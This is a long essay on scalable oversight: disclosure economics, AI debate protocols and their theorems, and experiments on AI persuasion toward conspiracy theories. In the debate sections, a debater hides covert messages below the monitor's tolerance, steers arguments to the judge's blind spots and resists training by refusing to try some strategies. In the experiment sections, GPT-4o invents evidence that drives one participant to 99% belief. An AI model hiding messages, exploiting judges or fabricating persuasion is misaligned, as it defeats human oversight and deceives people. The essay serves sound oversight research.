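The fraud could still become expensive later. If a client gives Madoff $1 million and he reports gains of 10% a year, the balance will be about $6.7 million after 20 years. If Madoff has not invested the money, he needs at least $5.7 million from other people to repay the client. The consequences of confessing also get worse as the sum grows, so a fraudster may keep up a lie so large that he would not have started with it.

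How hard a fraud is to carry out also depends on what evidence the overseers ask for. While EY accepted the trustee's word, Wirecard needed only an email to fake €150 million. If EY had insisted on confirmation directly from the bank, Wirecard would have needed either a corrupt banker or €150 million. An honest company could have passed the same check by asking its bank to reply. In the terms of Kartik's model, overseers can raise the cost of lying without raising the cost of telling the truth, as long as they get their evidence from someone the liar does not control.

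## Misleading a judge with true statements

A judge can hear only true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. Madoff's claim that the SEC had examined his firm was true, but it misled investors because they assumed that the examiners had verified his trades. Checking the claim would not have protected them. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes AI agents that mislead by arranging true fragments to suggest a false story.

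The argument that truth has an advantage relies on an opponent finding a flaw, but a selection of true statements may not contain one. Economists have studied how much a speaker can sway a judge by choosing what to disclose, which depends largely on what the judge knows about that choice.

### Why silence can give a seller away

Suppose a man selling a used car has a mechanic's report that scores it from 1 to 10, with every score equally common. He can show the report or hide it, but he cannot fake it. If no sellers showed their reports, a buyer would assume the average score, 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, a buyer would assume that a hidden score is between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning continues until only sellers with a 1 hide their reports, and the buyer can then infer their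 score.

Economists call this *unravelling*. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a general version, in which a seller may be as vague as he likes but never false. The seller can always disclose everything, so he will report something else only if it makes the buyer think at least as well of the product. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, so her estimate is never too high either. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

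The result needs several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The buyer can verify what the seller shows her | Every seller can claim a 10 |
| She knows what he could have shown her | Sellers with bad reports can pretend they have none |
| She is suspicious of silence | She values silent sellers' cars at 5.5, when they average 3 |
| She can take in everything | The seller shows her only the best facts |
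| Showing the facts costs nothing | Some sellers of good cars stay silent too |

Suppose only half of 1,000 sellers have a report, and the other 500 cannot prove they lack one. If the 200 sellers with scores of 1 to 4 also stay silent, the silent sellers' cars are worth about 4.6 on average ((500 × 5.5 + 200 × 2.5) ÷ 700). None of those 200 would gain by showing their reports, so the unravelling stops. The buyer is still right on average, but she values a car that scored 1 at 4.6. A judge has the same problem when reading a model's account of a successful experiment without knowing how many earlier attempts failed.

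Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a product has been through 20 tests and the buyer has time to look at three. A bad product that passes each test half the time will almost certainly have three passes to show, and so will a good one that passes 90% of the time. If the buyer picks three tests at random instead, the bad product passes all three only 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% for the good one. A judge with little time therefore learns much more by choosing what to check than by reading what the generator has chosen.

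### When somebody wants the truth to come out

A judge who isn't suspicious of silence might still learn the truth if someone else has a reason to reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition, and competition is not generally enough for a judge who is neither. But even an unsophisticated judge can reach the right decision if the parties' interests are opposed enough.

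Selective true statements won't mislead a judge if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants her to know it. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit have the same set of authentic documents. If the judge thinks too well of the defendant, the plaintiff will produce the documents that correct this, and if she thinks too badly of him, the defendant will. She only has to believe the documents she is shown, without working out what anyone's silence means. Debate between AI systems relies on much the same idea.

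Competition can also make things worse. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug would work for them. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

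If both companies stay silent, the cautious patients buy nothing and each company sells to 25% of all patients. If only one discloses, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works but loses the rest of the less cautious patients to its rival, which sells to 40%. If both disclose, each sells to 34%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, even though both would sell more if both disclosed than if neither did.

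The result changes if each company can also disclose whether its rival's drug works. Each then gains by exposing the other's failures, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. This suggests that two generators that each promote their own answer may reveal less than two that can produce evidence about each other's answers.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can obscure the other side's evidence with useless messages. A judge who has ten minutes to read a very long transcript isn't protected from this.

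### Claims that cost nothing to make

If the judge cannot check a claim and lying carries no penalty, economists call the claim *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in this case a sender reports, in effect, only a range that contains the truth. Kartik's model falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, because his senders can lie but face a penalty for it.

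For example, suppose job applicants deserve ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants a rating 10 points higher than she deserves. The employer cannot trust an exact number, because everyone would exaggerate. But he can trust an applicant who tells him only whether she deserves more or less than 30. He rates the lower group 15 and the upper group 65, the average rating each group deserves. An applicant who deserves exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from both ratings, so she doesn't care which one she gets. Everyone below her prefers 15 and everyone above her prefers 65, so they all answer truthfully.

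This works because the applicants' interests partly match the employer's. If they all wanted the highest possible rating, they would all claim to be in the upper group, and he would learn nothing. A generator rewarded only when the judge accepts its answer likewise has reason to call every answer correct, so its assurance should carry no weight unless the judge can check it.

### How honest evidence can convict the innocent

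In the disclosure models, a speaker decides which of his facts to reveal. But he may also be able to decide which facts anyone finds out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full result.

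Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all, because each is only 30% likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would convict the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 3/7. The chance that a defendant is guilty, given this result, is

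(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows only 30 are guilty. She reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. The judge's beliefs after the investigation have to average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. She convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely, so if she convicts a share c of all defendants, 0.5c cannot exceed 0.3, which means c is at most 0.6.

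The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 cases correctly by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones, but she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone. She would do better with a stricter standard. If she required a 90% chance of guilt, the prosecutor could win convictions against at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33%, of defendants, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

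Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would give the prosecutor more than this, even one that let him lie. A judge who reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor's motives would discount his lies, so the prosecutor could get past 60% only with a judge who makes mistakes.

The prosecutor's advantage depends on controlling which evidence exists. An unexpected witness could ruin his plan, because US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. A defence lawyer who can order more tests would also weaken the prosecutor's advantage. The judge is only just willing to convict, so another informative test could save the defendant but not make his position worse. A generator that chooses which tests to run on its own program has some of the same control over the evidence, and it has less if the judge can run other tests.

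The prosecutor doesn't have to be forced to report every result, as long as he cannot fake one and the judge knows which investigation he carried out. She will then be suspicious if he withholds the result, as in Milgrom's model. If she doesn't know, he could order ten investigations and show her only the most damaging result. Major medical journals guard against this by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling any patients.

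### Training models in persuasion

Cheng and You (2025) used this theory in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* to build an environment for testing and training persuaders. One model, the sender, tries to make another, the receiver, more supportive of a claim. The claims are mostly controversial ones from online debates and earlier persuasion research. The receiver rates each claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's score is how far that rating moves in the intended direction.

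With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B, against the same receiver. They tried two training algorithms and tested the results on two other receivers as well. The average gains over three rounds were:

| Receiver | Before training | After training |
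|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.58 to 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 to 0.87 |

The sender had therefore learned to exploit more than one receiver. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the training, since even the untrained sender moved Mistral-7B much further than the trained sender moved Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiment is weaker evidence about persuasion with true statements. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report his results truthfully, but the models here were rewarded only for how much they changed the receiver's view. Their most common strategy was to offer evidence, which could have been selective, invented or fair. In other experiments, training on approval made models fabricate more, so it is risky to assume that these models stayed honest. Experiments that forbid false claims can help separate the effect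 of selecting evidence from the effect of lying.

### A correct verdict from a slanted argument

A debater could also mislead a judge about something other than the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who argues that it is unsafe is right and deserves to win, but she also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can honestly show that the bridge is unsafe in many ways, so she can choose the evidence that hints at poor maintenance.

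In their framework, *strategic interactive oversight*, a debater wants both to win the debate and to convey something else to the judge. They study how much she can convey without endangering her win. They apply the framework to a debate with cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for long computations with random steps. At each step, one debater states the probability that the next bit is a 1, and the protocol draws the bit with that probability. The opponent can object if the stated probability looks wrong, and the judge checks only the disputed step.

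Honest debaters have to estimate these probabilities, so the protocol tolerates small errors. A debater can use this tolerance to send a hidden yes-or-no message by stating every probability slightly too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". If the bias is small enough, an honest opponent has no grounds to object and the verdict hardly changes.

One biased step reveals almost nothing, but the bias adds up over many steps. Suppose a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the expected number of heads is 5,100 or 4,900, and chance usually moves the total by about 50. Someone who guesses which way the coin is biased by checking whether there are more than 5,000 heads will be right about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues prove that, with a bias of Δ and T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the message is known.

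However, the theorem guarantees that the debater can safely use only a tiny bias. Even for the least sensitive computations it covers, the bias must be below 1/2,400, and a bias of that size would need nearly six million steps to match the coin example. A debate in ordinary language probably leaves much more room for bias, since a single well-chosen photograph of a rusty bolt could suggest poor maintenance. But Holland and colleagues did not test their theory on real models.

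As a defence, they also propose letting the opponent object to the average error over many recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, so a constant bias shows up. Averaging over more than 256 steps starts to catch biases that would previously have escaped detection. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose bias is large enough to catch wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has more to check, and a debater could presumably avoid detection by switching the direction of the bias in a prearranged pattern.

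Holland and colleagues measure how much the debate reveals about the hidden message, not whether the judge ends up believing something false. The hint that poor maintenance damaged the bridge may be true. If it is false, the opponent has little reason to correct it, because he is trying to show that the bridge is safe and gains nothing by defending the maintenance crew. Milgrom and Roberts's condition can therefore hold for the question under debate but fail for everything else the judge learns.

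## What has been proved about debates before a weak judge

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a party who is right can correct the judge by producing a document. If two AI systems disagree about a computation with a billion steps, the one that is right has no evidence short enough for the judge to check. The debate then needs rules that narrow the disagreement until the judge can check what is left. Computer scientists have designed several such sets of rules and proved under what conditions they work.

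### One path through a tree of arguments

A game with matches shows how a disagreement can shrink. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of six, and whoever takes the last match wins. Alice claims that the first player can always win. She is wrong, but a judge who doesn't know the game would have to check all 13 ways the game can go to be sure. These possibilities form a tree that branches wherever a player has a choice.

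Bob disputes the claim, so they play, with Alice going first. She takes one match, which commits her to two sub-claims, that she can win if Bob takes one match and that she can win if he takes two. She could win if he took one but not if he took two, so he takes two. Three matches remain. Alice takes one, which commits her to winning whether Bob takes one or both of the last two. He takes both. The judge only has to see that the table is empty and that Bob moved last.

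Because Alice's original claim was false, she could not have won against every move open to Bob. There was therefore always a false sub-claim, and Bob kept pointing to one. The judge saw only one path through the tree, which saves a great deal of work in a longer game. With 100 matches there are more than 5 × 10^20 possible games, but none takes more than 100 moves.

Irving and colleagues make the same point about the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion-level program's move is good, but a second copy of the program can reply to it, and the two can play on until the novice can count the score. An argument in words also has a tree of points and counterpoints. In the debate about Alaska and Bali, the debaters never discuss Bali's beaches because they follow a single line of argument about the passport. If the debater who proposed Alaska switches to Hawaii, she loses because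 she has not answered the objection to Alaska.

One path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both sides play well. If Bob had taken one match on his first turn instead of two, Alice could have won, and the judge would have accepted a false claim.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program. The program must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of "fast".

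The problems such a judge can solve alone form a class called P. If a single generator can show the judge a solution, as in consultancy, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a sudoku. If an opponent can reply, the judge can settle harder problems, and more rounds of replies extend the range further.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can solve any problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. They include playing perfectly in any game with a limited number of moves and counting the primes below a very large number. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

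The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the right side wins if both debaters play optimally. The proof is short, because a textbook result allows any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE to take the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is a check that runs in polynomial time. The answer is yes if there is a statement x₁ such that for every reply x₂ there is a statement x₃, and so on, that makes the check succeed. This is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy when she makes the odd-numbered statements and Bob makes the others. The judge therefore only has to run H at the end.

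Under the theorem's assumptions, convincing the judge is never easier than being correct, because Bob has a winning reply to every false claim. Those assumptions are that both debaters can always find the best move, even if this takes an astronomical amount of computing, and that the judge is always right about the last step. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

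The judge may have to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a computation with about a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob then gives the number of a step he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits because 2^20 is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it, for a total of 23 bits. A computation with a billion steps would need 33.

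The debaters can even do most of the judging. Alice writes out every step the judge would take to decide the debate, Bob points to one that she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a human judge would also have to understand what those few bits are about.

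### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob could beat Alice at matches because he could work out which sub-claim was false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater cannot do this. One of its examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although quick tests prove that it isn't prime.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Her opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say which one, he would need to know roughly where the factor is. If he could keep identifying the false statement as she halved the range, he would have factored the number after about 1,000 rounds.

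The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying she is sure that one of its steps is wrong but doesn't know which. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. His failure to find her mistake is therefore weak evidence that she hasn't made one. Other obfuscated arguments look more like honest ones, and the honest debater may have no such explanation.

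Suppose an argument has 10,000 necessary steps and exactly one is wrong. If nobody knows where the error is and there is time to check only 50 steps, the chance of finding it is 0.5%. A judge who was 50% sure that the argument was sound will be only about 50.1% sure after seeing 50 correct steps. If the argument could fail only when at least 500 steps were wrong, checking 50 at random would expose a false conclusion about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or if it would take many errors to overturn it.

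Experiments begun by Barnes and colleagues showed how common the problem is. People debated physics questions, and a judge tried to pick the right answer. The dishonest debater could choose a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong. She then argued that the sub-claim was true and that it implied her answer. If her opponent challenged the sub-claim, she defended it in the same way.

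Each challenge therefore gives her about an even chance of ending up defending a true claim. After ten rounds, the chance that she is still defending a falsehood is about 0.1% (0.5^10). If her opponent doesn't challenge the sub-claims, she can use the false ones as premises, which makes her wrong answer easy to defend. Cross-examining a copy of her would not help much, because she doesn't know which of her sub-claims are false.

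As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in. By then the two sides disagreed very little about any single step, with the largest gap being between a probability of 96% and one of nearly 100%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. The evidence is weaker for debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater could also be vague or change the subject, which made it harder to tell how much the obfuscated arguments helped.

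This problem removes much of the benefit expected from the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, a judge can trust only the conclusions in a class called MA. These are the conclusions for which a single generator can write a proof that a fast program can check using random numbers. The debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and have the program check them for mistakes.

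### When the honest side can check every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for debaters with limited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about their work, gives the example of an AI system that reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People have to decide what counts as a clear flaw, so if there are 2,000 studies, checking the review directly could take 2,000 human judgements.

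In their protocol, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her predictions of what a person would decide about each study. Bob then disputes one step, and a person decides the debate by judging that step alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits both the number of human judgements and the computing the honest side needs. The number of judgements stays the same however long the computation is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computing than solving the problem directly would take, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. The result still holds if human judgements vary at random, and they have checked the main theorem for that case with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. For problems of this kind, they have therefore proved a version of the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

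The theorem assumes that Alice can break her work into steps that a person can judge, and that the steps are few enough for her to write out and Bob to check. This assumption may fail for much of what a capable model has learned. An experienced physicist can be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could follow step by step. A model may likewise have learned shortcuts that would take an impractical number of steps to explain.

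Explaining only the disputed step makes Alice's argument shorter, but obfuscated arguments become possible again if neither debater knows which step is wrong. Suppose Alice's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation has a million steps. If she writes out her own 1,000 and then explains only the one that Bob challenges, she writes 2,000. But Bob then has to know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong before she has explained any of them.

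The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which range the smaller one is in. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, but she would have to factor the product. The idea works only for some kinds of problem.

### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, no longer requires Bob to name the false sub-claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there.

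In the argument with one wrong step in 10,000, Bob can give every step a 99.99% chance of being right. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she can't pick a step for which his estimate is clearly off. But if errors are independent, his estimates imply only about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) that all 10,000 steps are right, which is far too low to support her conclusion.

But an honest Alice with a sound argument of 10,000 necessary steps would face the same difficulty, because she would have to persuade the judge that the probability of each step is 100% and not 99.99%. The guarantee therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims only slightly change the conclusion. If there is a stable argument for the truth, the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses.

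The guarantee has two other limits. It applies on average, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small share of questions. Bob also has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, but the reply may depend on her strategy in a complicated way, which makes it harder to find by training. In the FAR.AI talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a researcher from the UK government's AI Security Institute notes that developers also have to make sure training converges. A model could prevent this by refusing to try certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them.

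*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problem with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 relevant papers support it, and she says that 66 do. Each paper is a sub-claim, because it may be hard to settle whether that paper is correct and supports her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers really support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones are false, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one.

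If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single false claim could have overturned the majority, and Bob's chance might have been as low as 2%. Under the protocol, Alice therefore loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

To measure sensitivity in general, give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

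ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

In the example, any 17 errors among the 66 papers would overturn the conclusion. Each paper therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, he picks a false one at least 1/ρ of the time.

A person may not be able to judge a sub-claim until the debaters have split it several more times. With d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels like the one above, that minimum is about 1.7%, but 300 repetitions would catch Alice more than 99% of the time. Checking the whole argument would mean judging nearly a million final claims (99^3).

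Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to calculate the weights, without working out which sub-claims are false. An honest Alice has a harder job, because she must split her claim in a way that isn't too sensitive and answer every sub-claim correctly. If she can do that, honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the other one does.

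The protocol stops obfuscated arguments by banning all highly sensitive arguments, including sound ones. If a proof has 10,000 necessary steps, its sensitivity is 10,000, so Alice would lose with it even if every step were right. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if any one of them were wrong. The ban is a bigger drawback in mathematics, where most proofs are like this, but there a computer can sometimes check every step instead.

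They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements. Finding a false sub-claim then takes a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^d. A protocol might need fewer questions if it could use the judge's internal workings, as some proof systems do when the judge is a computer program. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for people, because it would be like reading the code that produces a person's judgements.

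If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a single generator proves the result of a computation that relies on human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, one version works when changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. This suggests that an opponent is most useful when an argument depends on a few steps and the opponent can tell which of them is wrong.

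### A judge who keeps making the same mistake

Repeating a debate 300 times also requires 300 human judgements. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time at random, and one lost debate is enough to reject a claim, an honest Alice would win all 300 only about 5% of the time. Random errors like this are fairly easy to fix by having several people answer each question and vote.

Systematic errors are harder to fix. Suppose the judge of the match game wrongly believes that whoever takes the last match loses. Bob plays perfectly and takes the last match, but he loses the debate every time they repeat it. The theorems don't cover this case, because they treat the judge's verdict on the last step (or the average verdict, if it varies at random) as correct by definition.

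Real judges do make predictable errors. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that 369 human judges shifted an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used rhetoric designed to exploit their biases.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to make debate tolerate such errors. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. Under the proposal, Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions of his choice. If Alice's case depends on one decisive question, Bob can overrule the judge on it. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can always win if she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors, and she can't win otherwise.

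However, the result depends on which questions the 1% is measured on. Trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. If the judge is wrong on 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but the debaters steer half their debates to questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong in half of the debates. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about those.

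A commenter on the post objects that the judgements bearing on a particular claim may be a tiny fraction of all the judgements anyone could ask for. Bob could then overrule all of them while staying under the 1% limit, and an honest Alice could not win. The commenter also asks how anyone could estimate the judge's error rate on questions without known answers. Someone replies that one could raise the limit until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but admits that this isn't a great solution.

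Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the same institute, has studied how a dishonest debater could use such errors. In the abstract of the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. For example, if the judge believes that heavy objects always fall faster, Alice can split a false claim about physics so that the error ends up in a statement about falling objects. Bob correctly points to the false sub-claim, but the judge sides with Alice.

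*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, develops this argument. According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), systematic errors by the judge can let the dishonest side win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Good average accuracy offers little protection, because a debater could steer towards the claims that the judge handles worst.

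A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If each of 11 jurors has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a common misconception raises each juror's chance of being wrong to 60%, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror. A debater who can steer the argument will do best by looking for questions on which most jurors are likely to be wrong.

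Diverse juries should have fewer such questions, because a debater has to find a mistake that most of the jurors share. Carro and colleagues have begun to test juries of people and of models, with mixed results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that different models often accept the same wrong answers, so juries of models may be harder to make diverse than juries of people.

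## Experiments in which AI argues people towards true or false beliefs

The proofs about debate all assume that the judge hears from two debaters. Most people who talk to a chatbot hear only from the chatbot, as in consultancy, so the proofs don't apply to them. Experiments can test whether truth still has an advantage by having the same AI system argue for a true position with some people and for a false one with others.

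*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A language model then tried to convince a random half of them that the theory was true ("bunking") and the other half that it was false ("debunking"), and everyone rated the theory again. A separate model with web access classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

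In three of the four experiments, the model's instructions explicitly allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. The conversations were short, typically about five minutes in the first three experiments.

### The same model on both sides

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o retrained to remove its safeguards. Participants' average belief in the conspiracy theory started at 55, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), and the interval is consistent with a truth advantage of at most about one point. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which agreed to argue for the conspiracy theory 97% of the time. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against,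 again with no clear difference.

One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The ordinary GPT-4o endorsed the idea and made up evidence for it, and the participant ended the conversation 99% confident.

This is close to a direct test of the truth advantage, because the model's skill and instructions were the same on both sides. On average, the experiments found no advantage. But the participants had chosen theories they were undecided about. They would not have named a theory they found ridiculous, so the experiments leave out the cases in which a listener's existing knowledge protects them best.

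Very large changes of mind were less evenly split, with belief moving by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory but only 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large shifts. But part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40, and because the average starting belief was 55, more participants probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

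It may also be easier to create doubt than conviction, whatever the facts are. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI system either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident, but there was no sign that they could make anyone more confident. This can't fully explain the conspiracy results, because the average rise in those was about as large as the average fall.

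Participants in the first two experiments also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it argued for the conspiracy theory, and said it gave them more new information. Perhaps people who are unsure about a theory have already heard the standard objections to it, so the arguments for it are more likely to be new to them. But the paper also reports that, across all four experiments, participants rated the debunking AI slightly higher in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

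Correcting the AI's false claims worked well. After the conversation, people who had heard the case for their theory read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they had spoken to any AI. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted afterwards.

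That is better evidence for a truth advantage than the first conversations, because only the honest case held up when somebody checked it. But the second model had several advantages that a real opponent would rarely have all at once. It could read the first model's secret instructions, it spoke within minutes, it had the last word, and its listeners had just learned that they had probably been misled.

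### When the AI may use only true claims

In the third experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than in the first experiment.

The effect dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6 for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often started laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the ordinary model's effect without the rule. These weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the drop, and the refusals for the other three.

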